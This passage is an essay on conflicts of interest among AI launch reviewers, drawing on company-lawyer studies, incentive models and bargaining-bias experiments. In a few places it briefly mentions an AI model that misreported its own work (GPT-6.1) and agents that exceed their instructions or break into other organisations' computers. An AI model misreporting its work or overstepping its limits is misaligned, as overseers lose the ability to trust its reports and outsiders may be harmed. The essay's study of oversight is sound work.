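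OpenAI's own staff, however, found the problems with GPT-6.1 before release. A regulator might have less access to a model than they do, and less time with it. This seems a better argument for keeping the company's own launch review alongside a government's than for leaving review to the company alone.

OpenAI's executives also had some oversight. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety decisions. They also confirmed that the board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release. But the committee's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff.

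### How refusing to launch can promote a company

Refusing to launch a model can be good publicity. It suggests to investors that the company has built something powerful, and to regulators and cautious customers that the company behaves responsibly. In February 2019, OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because of the danger of misuse. Some researchers accused the company of seeking attention. OpenAI published the model in stages and released the full version nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

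As the blocking rule showed, reviewers can become too ready to block launches if they get credit for well-publicised refusals. A reviewer who also speaks for the company may even prefer making news by refusing a launch over quietly delaying it while engineers fix the fault.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it would not release the model to the general public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The case is useful because outsiders have checked that claim. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Anthropic could therefore advertise the model's power and its own caution in one announcement, while offering chosen organisations something their competitors could not have.

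If the restriction had been only a stunt, Anthropic would probably have exaggerated the danger. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice.

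Finding a flaw means noticing, for example, that a program mishandles very long passwords, while exploiting it means writing an attack that uses the mistake to take control of the computer. Flaws often become public before everyone has installed the fix, so a model that quickly turns known flaws into working attacks is dangerous even if it discovers nothing new. The part of Anthropic's claim that Epoch AI confirmed, about exploiting flaws, is therefore enough to justify some restriction. The less certain part, about finding flaws, matters more for Project Glasswing because organisations must find their flaws before they can fix them, though working attacks also help show which flaws are urgent.

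The seven-month figure also suggests how much time a restriction could gain. If the trend had continued, ordinary progress would have produced models with the same ability by about November. Anthropic used only part of that time before releasing Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

People who think the restriction was warranted can point out that defenders got the model first and everyone else got it once it had safeguards. A sceptic could describe the same two months as an unusually effective advertisement for Fable 5. Epoch AI's review is strong evidence against the claim that there was nothing to restrict. But a true warning can also sell a product, so the review doesn't show how much Anthropic cared about the publicity.

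What a company gives up by holding back a model may be a better guide to its motive, since a company that only wants attention will try to give up little. By this standard, OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 looks fairly sincere. It gave up a planned release on the eve of its own conference and said the model had misreported its own work, which is less flattering than calling a model too powerful to release. Jackson, who expected people to dismiss the announcement as publicity, pointed out that many AI developers sincerely believe in the dangers and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. It is harder to judge how much Anthropic lost through its restriction, because the attention may later have won back some of the roughly two months of general sales it gave up.

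### The limits of launch cases as evidence

Most decisions to delay a model probably never become public. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, described some when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said that the committee had formally requested the delay of a model twice, that its questions had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging, but noted that details of when and why the committee had acted were missing. Some rushed launches also stay out of public view because nobody complained to a reporter.

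The cases also include no comparison group of reviewers who judged similar models but did no promotional work. They involve only a handful of people in very different positions. Gennai spoke for Google's AI principles and reportedly overruled a negative review. Jain helped present GPT-5 and a year later told the press why GPT-6.1 was not good enough. Jain's example shows that someone who has promoted a company's products can still publicly support blocking one, but not how often that happens. In the two rushed launches, the best-documented pressures are a deadline and a competitor, which would also affect an approver who had never promoted anything.

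Comparing the launches of 2023 with those of 2026 does not solve the problem, because so much else changed in between. Google was chasing a rival in early 2023, and no law required it to follow a published safety framework. By September 2026 OpenAI faced such a law in California and new rules in the European Union, and leaders across the industry were asking for a slower pace. The products had changed too. An agent that exceeds its instructions can harm people who have never used it, a wider risk than a chatbot giving its user bad diving advice. The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because its gatekeepers had gained influence since 2024 or because its executives now expected a bad launch to hurt them more.

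## How pay and competing targets weaken checking: evidence from company lawyers and compliance officers

Companies have employed lawyers and compliance officers as gatekeepers for decades, in large enough numbers for researchers to compare people with different pay and duties. Too few AI launches are known for such a comparison. A company's chief lawyer, usually called the general counsel, is supposed to keep the company within the law and watch for misconduct. Many general counsels also help plan new products and own shares in the company. Their work is quite different from testing an AI model, but they too must check on a business that rewards them for helping it grow.

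### Why rewarding one job weakens the other

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. Tying pay to the measured tasks makes the worker try harder, but it also changes how the worker divides attention between tasks. The paper's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to put more into teaching, while critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear writing.

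At an AI company, promotion is easier to measure than checking. The company can count sign-ups, sales and press coverage within days of a launch. But when a safety lead finds no problems, it is hard to tell whether the model is safe or the testing was careless.

Suppose the lead puts effort *a* into checking and *b* into promotion. Each unit of checking brings a reward *w*, and each unit of promotion a reward *v*. These rewards can include reputation and satisfaction as well as money. The effort costs the lead

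(*a*² + *b*²)/2 + 0.5*ab*.

Because of the squared terms, each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. The final term, 0.5*ab*, makes the tasks compete, so that an hour of checking costs more when the lead is already busy promoting. The lead chooses the efforts that make *wa* + *vb*, minus this cost, as large as possible. At that point one more unit of either task brings in exactly what it costs, which means *w* = *a* + 0.5*b* and *v* = *b* + 0.5*a*. Solving the two equations gives

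*a* = (*w* − 0.5*v*)/0.75,

as long as both efforts are positive. If *w* stays at 1 while the reward for promotion rises, the lead's efforts change as follows:

| Reward for promotion (*v*) | Effort on checking (*a*) | Effort on promotion (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

Up to *v* = 0.5, the lead does no promotion, so the formula does not apply and checking stays at 1. Above that, checking falls to zero even though the company never cut the reward for checking.

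The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the 0.5*ab* term. Without it, checking would stay at 1 no matter how much the company paid for promotion. Competition between the tasks seems realistic in the week before a launch, when the lead has too few hours for either. At quieter times the two jobs might help each other, for example if the lead reread the test results to prepare an honest talk.

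The company could respond by rewarding checking more. With *v* at 1, raising *w* from 1 to 1.25 would bring checking back to 1. But the company can reward only what it can observe, and a poor measure of checking makes the lead's pay depend partly on luck. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this risk costs ½*rw*²*σ*², where *σ*² is the variance of the measurement error and *r* is how strongly the worker dislikes risk. Doubling *w* therefore quadruples this cost.

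For this reason, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even when it could measure some of the work well. The employer can also encourage a task by removing the rewards for competing tasks. If it can split the work between two people, it does best in their model to put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in the other. An AI company following this advice would pay its sales staff commission and its safety lead a salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom needed extra assumptions for the result about splitting jobs, and they called it suggestive.

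In this model the reviewer collects less evidence, whereas under the blocking rule in the first section, a personal gain made the reviewer accept more risk on the same evidence. A lead who would honestly block any AI model with more than a 5% chance of serious harm may still approve a dangerous one because a shallow test missed the danger.

### What happened when companies hired executive lawyers

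In *Executive Lawyers* (2016), Morse, Wang and Wu looked for this kind of trade-off at American companies in the S&P 1500 index between 1995 and 2012. They called a general counsel an executive lawyer if he or she had been among the company's best-paid officers for at least three years. The share of companies with an executive lawyer rose from 33% to 44% over the period.

The researchers separated two kinds of failure. Compliance failures were alleged insider trading by executives and misstated accounts that led to action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. Both involve forms that the general counsel signs. Monitoring failures were alleged securities frauds over which shareholders sued, excluding dismissed cases, and breaches of any other law that ended in a paid settlement. These breaches ranged from patent disputes to personal injury. The researchers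 dated each failure to when the misconduct allegedly happened, which could be years before anyone discovered it.

The first test measured the effect of having an executive lawyer by comparing 536 companies that hired one with 792 similar companies that did not, over the two years before and after the hire. Relative to the earlier rates, compliance breaches fell by about 50% and monitoring breaches by about 32%. The underlying numbers are small. In a given year before the hire, about 54 in every 1,000 of these companies allegedly committed securities fraud, and hiring a lawyer was associated with about 17 fewer.

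The companies chose whether to hire lawyers, so the lawyers may not deserve all the credit. A company might hire a lawyer as part of a wider clean-up, for example. Morse and colleagues looked for changes in board independence, shareholder rights and ownership by large investors at the same time, and found none. Companies might also hire lawyers because they expect trouble, which would make the lawyers look less effective than they were.

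### Lawyers with more stock-linked pay

The second test examined how companies paid their lawyers. The researchers calculated how much each lawyer's shares and options would gain if the share price rose by 1%. The average gain was $55,000, about 6% of the chief executive's. About a third of the lawyers would have gained nothing.

Companies that grant a lot of stock may be riskier in the first place, which could distort a comparison between lawyers with large and small holdings. Morse and colleagues therefore also used the lawyers' previous jobs. A lawyer from a law firm has built a reputation on legal caution and has rarely worked on business strategy, while one from another company is more used to strategy work. The researchers assumed that stock-linked pay would at first influence the lawyers from law firms less. Among 414 hires at matched companies, they then tested whether larger stock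 incentives were associated with more breaches when the lawyer had come from another company.

Hiring a lawyer reduced securities fraud less when the lawyer had high stock incentives. A typical hire lowered the rate from about 54 in 1,000 companies to about 37, while a hire with high stock incentives lowered it only to about 50. High incentives here are one standard deviation above average, meaning the lawyer gained about $22,000 more from each 1% rise in the share price.

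Hiring a typical lawyer cut the original fraud rate by 31.4%, but hiring one with high stock incentives cut it by 6.6%, about four-fifths less. Morse and colleagues summarised this as preventing 25% fewer breaches, but that figure is the 24.8-percentage-point difference between the two cuts, measured against the original fraud rate.

An earlier draft, *Executive Gatekeepers* (Morse, Wang and Wu, 2015), put the loss at between 67% and 90% of the benefit. The estimate hardly changed in the 2016 version, although the figure there looks much lower because it is calculated on a different basis. As a share of the benefit, the 2016 figure is about 79%, or 89% after allowing for the chief executive's own stock incentives. Unlike the 2016 version, the draft matched companies by their risk of being sued and included a score meant to pick up undetected accounting fraud. On that score, stock-linked pay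 undid only 12% to 19% of the improvement.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The four-fifths figure combines estimates from two different comparisons. In the strictest version of the 2016 test, the result for securities fraud was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the result for general lawsuits was not significant even at that level. The evidence was somewhat firmer for shareholder lawsuits that did not overlap with SEC accounting cases.

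There was also some evidence that the lawyers may have shifted their effort to business planning. Companies that recruited their lawyers from other companies and gave them large stock incentives invested about 5% more in equipment and buildings, and were more likely to file patents. Morse and colleagues urged caution because a lawyer's contribution to business planning is hard to measure. Still, the results fit the multitask model, in which workers move effort to the better-rewarded task rather than simply working less.

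### Why signed work held up better

Stock-linked pay had no detectable effect on compliance breaches. Morse and colleagues thought this was probably because such breaches damage a lawyer's reputation. A signature on a false filing identifies the general counsel who signed it, but no one signs a statement that they looked hard enough for fraud. Lawyers can also face personal legal penalties. According to the 2015 draft, a record number of American general counsels faced fraud charges in federal court in 2007, most of them after a scandal over backdated stock options.

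Neglecting monitoring seems to carry less personal risk. In *The Role of the Chief Legal Officer in Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Robert Bird, Paul Borochin and John Knopf reported that chief executives and finance chiefs left more often after shareholders sued their company, but chief lawyers did not. They also found evidence in favour of well-paid lawyers, because among sued companies, those with a highly paid chief lawyer performed much better on the stock market in the long run.

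The compliance result is less certain than it first appears because SEC accounting cases are rare. Its margin of error includes an effect about as large as the one on securities fraud. The estimate for insider trading is more precise, and any harmful effect there is probably small.

If the distinction does hold, an AI safety lead with competing rewards would probably still run every required test and sign the results, but would cut back on open-ended work first. For example, some testers said that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o felt slightly off. Following up on that remark would have taken time, and no checklist required it. A lead who skipped such work would have little to fear, since nobody could easily show afterwards that one more day of testing would have found the problem.

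### Highly paid lawyers and aggressive accounting

*Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality* (Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam, 2015) found a similar pattern in company accounts. Companies whose general counsel was among their five best-paid officers had lower-quality financial reports and more aggressive accounting. But these lawyers also helped to keep their companies within the accounting rules. They seemed to tolerate some stretching of the figures and to stop it before it became illegal.

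One of the stretched figures was the litigation reserve, the money a company sets aside for lawsuits it may lose. Suppose a case could reasonably cost anything from $10 million to $30 million. The general counsel is well placed to judge the likely cost, and a low estimate makes this year's profit look better. A safety lead with an unclear test result has similar freedom, since "low risk" and "moderate risk" might both be defensible.

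This study is weaker evidence about share-based pay, because it measured how much the lawyers earned, not how closely their pay followed the share price. A company that likes aggressive accounting might promote a lawyer who already tolerates it, in which case the pay would not have changed anyone's judgement.

Al Mamun, Balachandran and colleagues (2018), in *Are Corporate General Counsels in Top Management Effective Monitors?*, found that companies with a lawyer in top management were less likely to suffer a sudden crash in their share price. Morse and colleagues had also found fewer breaches after companies hired highly paid lawyers. These findings make a reasonable case for giving gatekeepers senior, well-paid jobs. There is separate evidence against tying much of that pay to the share price, but a company could avoid that by paying a high salary.

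### Gatekeepers who hold a second job

There is little direct evidence on gatekeepers who formally hold two jobs. One fairly close parallel is the many American general counsels who are also their company's corporate secretary, the officer who attends board meetings, advises the directors and keeps the minutes. *An examination of legal risk when the Corporate Secretary is the Chief Legal Officer* (Aier, Hopkins and Shirley, 2024) sets out two opposite expectations about this arrangement. A general counsel usually answers to the chief executive, and so might give the board too favorable a picture. A former Apple executive who held both posts agreed to pay $2.2 million to settle SEC accusations of falsifying documents to hide backdated stock options. But someone who knows the company's legal problems in detail could also warn the directors earlier.

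The results mostly favoured combining the jobs. Richardson (2024) reports in *The Strategic-Asset GC* that the sample covered nearly 1,500 companies from 2003 to 2019. Richardson leads an association of company lawyers that gave the study an award. Companies that combined the jobs had fewer shareholder lawsuits and lower regulatory penalties, even after Aier and colleagues allowed for differences such as size and industry. The 105 companies that merged the jobs during the period went on to have fewer violations and lower penalties, while the 57 that separated them saw no consistent change.

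These benefits appeared only where the board had an above-average share of independent directors. A plausible reason is that a lawyer's warning is more useful to directors who are willing to challenge the chief executive. The fall in lawsuits may overstate the fall in misconduct, because a lawyer who keeps careful minutes makes the company harder to sue.

The study is evidence against the idea that any second job weakens a gatekeeper. But a corporate secretary works for the board, so this second job gives the lawyer regular contact with the people who oversee management. At OpenAI, the equivalent would be a safety lead who also served as secretary to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Presenting at a launch would instead bring the lead closer to customers and executives.

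Investment firms are a more direct test because their chief compliance officers are often also executives who run the business. Phinney, Minukuri and Cleary (2020), in *Reducing your Chances of Being Victimized by Bad Behavior*, studied 100 SEC actions against investment advisers. In 67 of them, the compliance officer had another role, such as chief executive or finance chief. They called this figure compelling, but we can't conclude much from it without knowing how common such dual roles are at other firms.

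As a rough comparison, Private Funds CFO's *Three-fifths of private fund CCOs wearing multiple hats* reports that at 4,561 registered advisers to private funds, at least 2,819 compliance officers, or 62%, had more than one job. If that rate is typical of all investment advisers, 67 cases out of 100 is close to what chance would produce. Phinney's firm, Convergence (2020), later counted 126 cases and found a share of 60%.

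In the later count, the share was higher, at 79%, among cases of fraud and embezzlement. This may be because an executive can steal more easily when they are also responsible for detecting theft. Firm size is another possible explanation, because a firm with five employees can rarely afford a separate compliance officer and may have few other controls.

Another figure from Private Funds CFO points the opposite way. Of the 277 firms that reported a past violation, only 118, or 43%, had a compliance officer with a second job. But large firms have more employees who might break a rule, and more money for a full-time compliance officer. Some firms may also have appointed a full-time officer only after a regulator caught them. None of these counts adjusts for firm size, so they do not show whether a second job makes violations more or less likely. Convergence also has a commercial interest in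 the answer, since it helps firms recruit compliance officers.

Individual cases are easier to interpret, though they do not show how common a problem is. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Advisor Fraud Charge Shows Hazards of 'Dual-Hat' CCOs* (2019) described a small North Carolina firm whose owner was also its compliance officer. The SEC charged the owner with defrauding clients by taking at least $367,000 in excess fees. The owner was responsible for checking the same fees they profited from. A separate compliance officer might have noticed, but the owner would have hired that officer and could have fired them.

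Even a clear link between second jobs and violations would be hard to interpret, because it could come from overload rather than a conflict between the jobs.

### What this means for safety staff who own shares

A person doesn't need an enormous fortune to have stock incentives as large as those in the lawyers' study. Someone with $2.2 million in company shares gains $22,000 when the price rises by 1%, which is the difference between average and high incentives in that study. The lawyers' competing work was business planning, not promotion, but either could take up a senior person's week.

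Safety staff may be more vulnerable than lawyers because they have no professional licence to lose and the law requires them to sign fewer documents at their own risk. If personal exposure protected the lawyers' signed work, an AI company could not assume that its required tests would be equally well protected. But many people go into AI safety because the risks worry them, which would mean a higher *w* in the worked example. With *w* at 1.5, checking stays at 1 even when the reward for promotion is also 1.5.

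Defenders of equity pay can reply that a disaster would cut the share price, so a lead who owns shares has a financial reason to prevent one. Suppose the lead owns $2 million in shares, a launch would raise their value by 5%, and a disaster would reduce it by 60%. The lead would gain $100,000 from the launch but lose $1.2 million in a disaster. A lead who considered only money would therefore oppose any launch with more than about an 8% chance of disaster.

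Shares would therefore restrain a reckless lead, but not enough. In the first section's example, a reviewer with nothing personal at stake blocked a launch when the risk exceeded 5%. Between 5% and 8%, the shares would still reward the lead for approving launches that do more harm than good, because a share price reflects the company's losses from a disaster, which may be much smaller than the harm to everyone else. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, however many people the company's model harms.

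Timing can weaken the restraint further. Armour, Gordon and Min argued in *Short-Changing Compliance* (2018) that managers with stock-based pay tend to spend too little on compliance, because misconduct often takes years to come to light and they may have sold their shares by then. At the American bank Wells Fargo, for example, widespread violations against customers continued for nearly a decade. If the lead in the example had an even chance of selling before a disaster affected the price, the threshold would double to about 17%.

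Options can weaken checking more than shares do. An option to buy at today's price becomes valuable if the price rises, but the holder can leave it unused if the price collapses. An employee whose options were granted years ago at a much lower price has more to lose and is in nearly the same position as a shareholder.

Armour and colleagues doubted that investors correct the problem by paying less for shares in companies that check their work badly, which would make managers feel the cost at once. They pointed out that companies disclose little about their compliance work, and argued that managers have a reason to keep quiet about it, since a company that spends heavily on preventing misconduct reveals that it has a lot of misconduct to prevent. AI companies publish more about their safety testing, but an investor would still struggle to tell a thorough test from a hurried one.

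The timing problem is smaller when a fault appears quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it, and few employees could have sold their shares in that time. Staff who must hold their shares for years would also still own them when problems that took longer to appear emerged.

However, the results for lawyers are hard to reconcile with the defence of equity. Larger stock incentives went with more securities fraud, even though this fraud harms a company's own shareholders and lawyers who owned shares should have had an especially strong reason to look for it. Shares would probably give a safety lead even less reason to look for harms that fall mainly on strangers, such as an agent breaking into another organisation's computers.

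A gatekeeper who owns shares still seems better than none, since even the lawyers with high stock incentives prevented some fraud.

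## How arguing for a product changes a reviewer's judgement

After agreeing to present a model, even a safety lead with no shares or bonus might underestimate its risk. This would lower *p*, the reviewer's estimate of the chance of serious harm, in the blocking rule from the first section. The lead would then sincerely but wrongly tell the board that the risk was low.

On the Monday of the launch decision, the model has given a few detailed answers it should have refused. The lead has spent a week collecting examples of the model's safeguards working, so those come to mind first. The lead may also set a lower standard for good news. *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004) quotes the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's description of how people ask "Can I believe it?" about a conclusion they want and "Must I believe it?" about one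 they do not. A lead who asks whether the bad answers could be a quirk of the test will usually find that they could. And if the lead has already told customers the safeguards work, expressing doubt now means taking that back.

### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and three colleagues tested whether it matters when people learn which side they are on. Autor (2006) describes the experiment in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. In each of 94 pairs, one person played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 and the other played the car driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. Each guessed what a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what settlement would be fair. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Delay cost both of them legal fees, and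 if they failed to agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

Some pairs of negotiators learned their sides before reading the case. Others read the case and wrote down their estimates first, then learned their sides just before negotiating. The pairs who knew from the start settled less often, and their estimates were further apart. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) put the effect of knowing first at 0.93 standard deviations for guesses about the judge's decision and 1.09 for views of a fair settlement, both of which are large effects for psychology.

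Everyone had read the same pages, so the difference must have come from how they read them. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that negotiators remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side. Someone who has already written down a neutral estimate would have to argue themselves out of it to favour their side, which is probably harder than reading selectively.

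In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's side first again made settlement less likely, but by much less than in the original. The effects on the two estimates were also smaller, at 0.39 and 0.65 standard deviations. A Bayesian analysis, which weighs rival explanations against the data, gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success because the results pointed in the same direction as the original. That seems a little generous, and the 1995 figures are probably best read as an upper limit.

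Gneezy and colleagues (2020) also found that order mattered. They asked 900 online workers to act as financial advisers and review two products, either before or after learning which one would earn them a commission. Advisers who knew about the commission before their review leaned towards the product that paid it. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, the share of advisers who believed a client would prefer that product differed by 34 percentage points between the two groups. However, nobody paid the advisers to report their beliefs accurately, so some may have given a convenient answer they did not believe.

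### Auditors and agents who tried to be impartial

Auditors resemble safety reviewers more than students playing litigants do. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. In one, a company had bought a loss-making football team for $200 million and recorded $212 million of goodwill as an asset, although the team would probably never earn anything. Half the auditors read that they were the company's external auditor, and the rest that they were working for an outside investor.

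Auditors told to act for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told to act for an investor. Their years of experience made no difference. The gap is modest, but a few words of instruction produced it, with no real client and no fee at stake. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because the consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

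The study had no neutral group, so some of the gap may come from auditors being too suspicious on an investor's behalf. When the auditors put their own figures on the accounts, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Having them work out their own figures before seeing the company's did not help. This result is compatible with the experiments on timing, because every auditor knew from the start whom they were working for. It suggests that changing the order of the questions is not enough once a reviewer knows which side they are working for.

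Moore and colleagues then tested whether people could drop a partisan view if they were paid to. They put 112 members of the public into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to negotiate the sale of a company. The agents first advised their clients on the company's value, then gave the researchers a private estimate that they had been told to make as impartial as possible. An agent earned an extra $3 if this estimate came within $3 million of the $14 million that eight professors of accounting and finance had settled on.

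The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Many agents suspected that their role had influenced them, but they underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

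Neither financial incentives nor chatting with the client had a detectable effect on the bias. Agents on a fixed fee were about as partisan in private as agents who earned more from a good deal or hoped for repeat business. In the third experiment, agents who had chatted with their clients were about as partisan as those who had only exchanged paperwork. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased ($1.4 million, against $3.5 million for the others), but this difference could have been chance. There were only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, so the experiments could have missed moderate effects. They also involved only a few dollars, so they are weak evidence about shareholdings like those of the company lawyers in the previous section.

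Moore and colleagues concluded that removing partisan allegiances may be the only way to remove the conflict. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a short role play, but other researchers have found that good intentions don't solve the problem. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a study in which people investigated a case of suspected cheating for either a university or the accused student. They were told to be fair and objective, but their judgements still favoured the side they were working for.

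### Believing what one has said in public

The agents may have been sticking to their public advice to look consistent, but people who start out pretending may come to believe what they say. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task and then paid them to tell someone else it was enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher, on a scale from −5 to 5, than people who received nothing. Those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 is a good enough reason to say something untrue, while someone who did it for $1 needs another reason and may decide that the task was quite interesting after all.

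Moore and colleagues suggest that this could be why pay made so little difference to their agents. If they are right, a safety lead who does colleagues a favour by presenting a product might come to believe the pitch more than one who gets a bonus for it. But each comparison in the 1959 experiment involved only 40 people, and a dull task is much easier to reinterpret than a failed safety test.

### Experienced debaters

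Students in a laboratory may give in to a role that a professional would resist. Schwardmann and colleagues therefore surveyed debaters, who regularly argue for assigned positions. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and were competing at four international competitions between 2019 and 2021. The organisers randomly assigned each team to argue for or against a motion, such as a motion to regret free movement within the European Union. The teams had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up.

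Just before speaking, the debaters estimated how likely factual statements were to be true, with a cash prize for accuracy. One statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, did the UK more harm than good. Before being assigned sides, the two groups had given the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were about 7 percentage points apart, each leaning towards the facts that helped its case. They also differed by about 6 points on how likely their side of the motion was to win in other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result.

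After an hour of debate, the two sides were still about 5 points apart on the facts and 8 on the chances of winning, and neither change from before the debate was statistically significant. The debaters had been listening, since they could list more arguments for the other side than before. When the researchers asked about the facts again the next day, about 80% of the gap left after the debate was still there.

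Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. The gap on factual questions was about 4 points among the more experienced debaters and 10 among the rest, but both groups were equally biased about which side would win. A safety lead with years of practice might likewise read individual test results fairly accurately but still be too confident in the overall case for launching.

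Across all the measures, the debaters' bias averaged about a fifth of the effect usually found in laboratory studies. Before the debate, the two sides did not differ significantly in how much money they gave to charities connected with the motion, though a small difference appeared afterwards. The effects also varied widely between motions, so an average across debates may be a poor guide to the bias in any particular launch.

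The 7-point gap separates two opposing sides, so each side moved by perhaps 3.5 points. Suppose the safety lead from the first section, whose personal stakes have already raised the blocking threshold to 10%, is reviewing a model with a true risk of 12%. If arguing for the product lowered the lead's estimate by 3.5 points, to 8.5%, the lead would approve the launch. But the debaters' answers averaged about 56%, and 3.5 points is a sixteenth of that. If the lead's estimate also fell by a sixteenth, to just over 11%, the lead would block the launch. The debating study doesn't show which is more realistic, because it did not measure beliefs about small risks.

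### How far this applies to safety reviewers

None of these participants was reviewing an AI model. They worked for minutes or hours with a few dollars or euros at stake, while a safety lead may spend months with a product and be responsible if it harms someone. The longer involvement could worsen the bias, but being responsible for harm could make the lead more careful. A lead also has colleagues who can object, and test results that are harder to reinterpret than testimony about a road accident.

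Reviewers can also look for more evidence, which most of these participants could not do, but their search may be biased. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) found that people who set out to persuade others gathered evidence selectively. A safety lead who expects a good result might rerun a failed test three times and never rerun a passed one. Each rerun would be defensible, and the final report would contain no false statement.

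Studying working professionals directly is difficult. Lawyers' predictions about their own cases lean towards their clients, but lawyers also choose which side to work for, as Spamann (2024) points out in a review of role-induced bias. Similarly, safety leads who agree to present a product may already have thought well of it, so a survey that found them more optimistic would not show that presenting had changed their minds. Random assignment avoids this problem, which makes the small experiments more informative than they might appear.

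### Reviewing first and promoting later

The experiments on timing suggest an easy precaution: have the lead finish the review before agreeing to promote the product. The lead in the example makes the decision on Monday and gives the talk on Thursday, but has known about the talk all along. That puts the lead closer to the bargainers who knew their side before they began reading.

Merely expecting to persuade others can change a person's own beliefs. In an experiment with 688 people, Schwardmann and van der Weele told some participants they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on an intelligence test (*Persuasion and self persuasion*, 2020). This made these participants about 6 percentage points more confident in their own performance, even though they stood to lose money by misjudging it. Greater confidence also made people more persuasive, so a company has a commercial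 reason to want presenters who believe in its product.

Reviewing first would help only if the lead wrote down a risk estimate before knowing who will present the model. This might work once. By the next launch, the lead would probably expect to be asked again, and would already have made public statements about the previous model. If the new version shared a weakness with the old one, reporting it would raise the question of why the lead had told customers the old one was safe. Moore and Loewenstein describe professionals who make small, ambiguous compromises and then continue because stopping would mean admitting that the earlier ones were wrong. AI companies release new models every few months, so every review after the first launch also comes after some promotion. Keeping reviewers out of launch work altogether, which a later section discusses, would avoid this.

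### Writing down the case against

Warning people about the bias does not seem to help much. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that telling bargainers about the bias changed neither the bias nor the settlement rate. The bargainers expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. People in debating also know about the problem, yet the debaters were still biased. Adjudicators at the competitions predicted the debaters' bias quite well, and even overestimated it on factual questions.

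Professionals may also be poor judges of rules about their own conflicts of interest. Carnegie Mellon University described research in which physicians and financial planners showed motivated bias when assessing such rules for their own field. A company that asks its safety lead whether presenting at launches is a problem should not rely too heavily on the answer.

Making people look for weaknesses in their own case worked much better. Babcock and colleagues ran the motorcycle case again with 98 business students, who all knew their sides before reading it. Half of them then had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Of these pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The average gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award was about $4,700 in these pairs and about $21,800 in the others.

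This is a large effect for a few minutes' work, but it comes from only 49 pairs. The instructions also told students that judges' awards often disappoint both sides, which may have led some of them to lower their guesses without thinking any harder about the case. The result seems at odds with the debating study, where hearing the other side for an hour had little effect. One possible reason is that people take a weakness more seriously when they find it themselves and have no opponent to beat.

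At a launch gate, the lead could write down the best reasons to delay before making a recommendation. The lead would find it harder to treat the bad answers as a quirk of the test after writing out what would follow if they reflected a real problem. The exercise would need to come early and affect the decision, because a lead who had already decided could fill the page with weak objections.

### Whether disclosure helps

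A company could instead let the lead keep both jobs and require the lead to disclose this to everyone. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* notes that disclosure is a common proposal for such conflicts, and that unintentional bias affects even well-meaning professionals. A reviewer who believes a biased estimate will still believe it after disclosing the conflict, so the people who hear the estimate have to correct for the bias.

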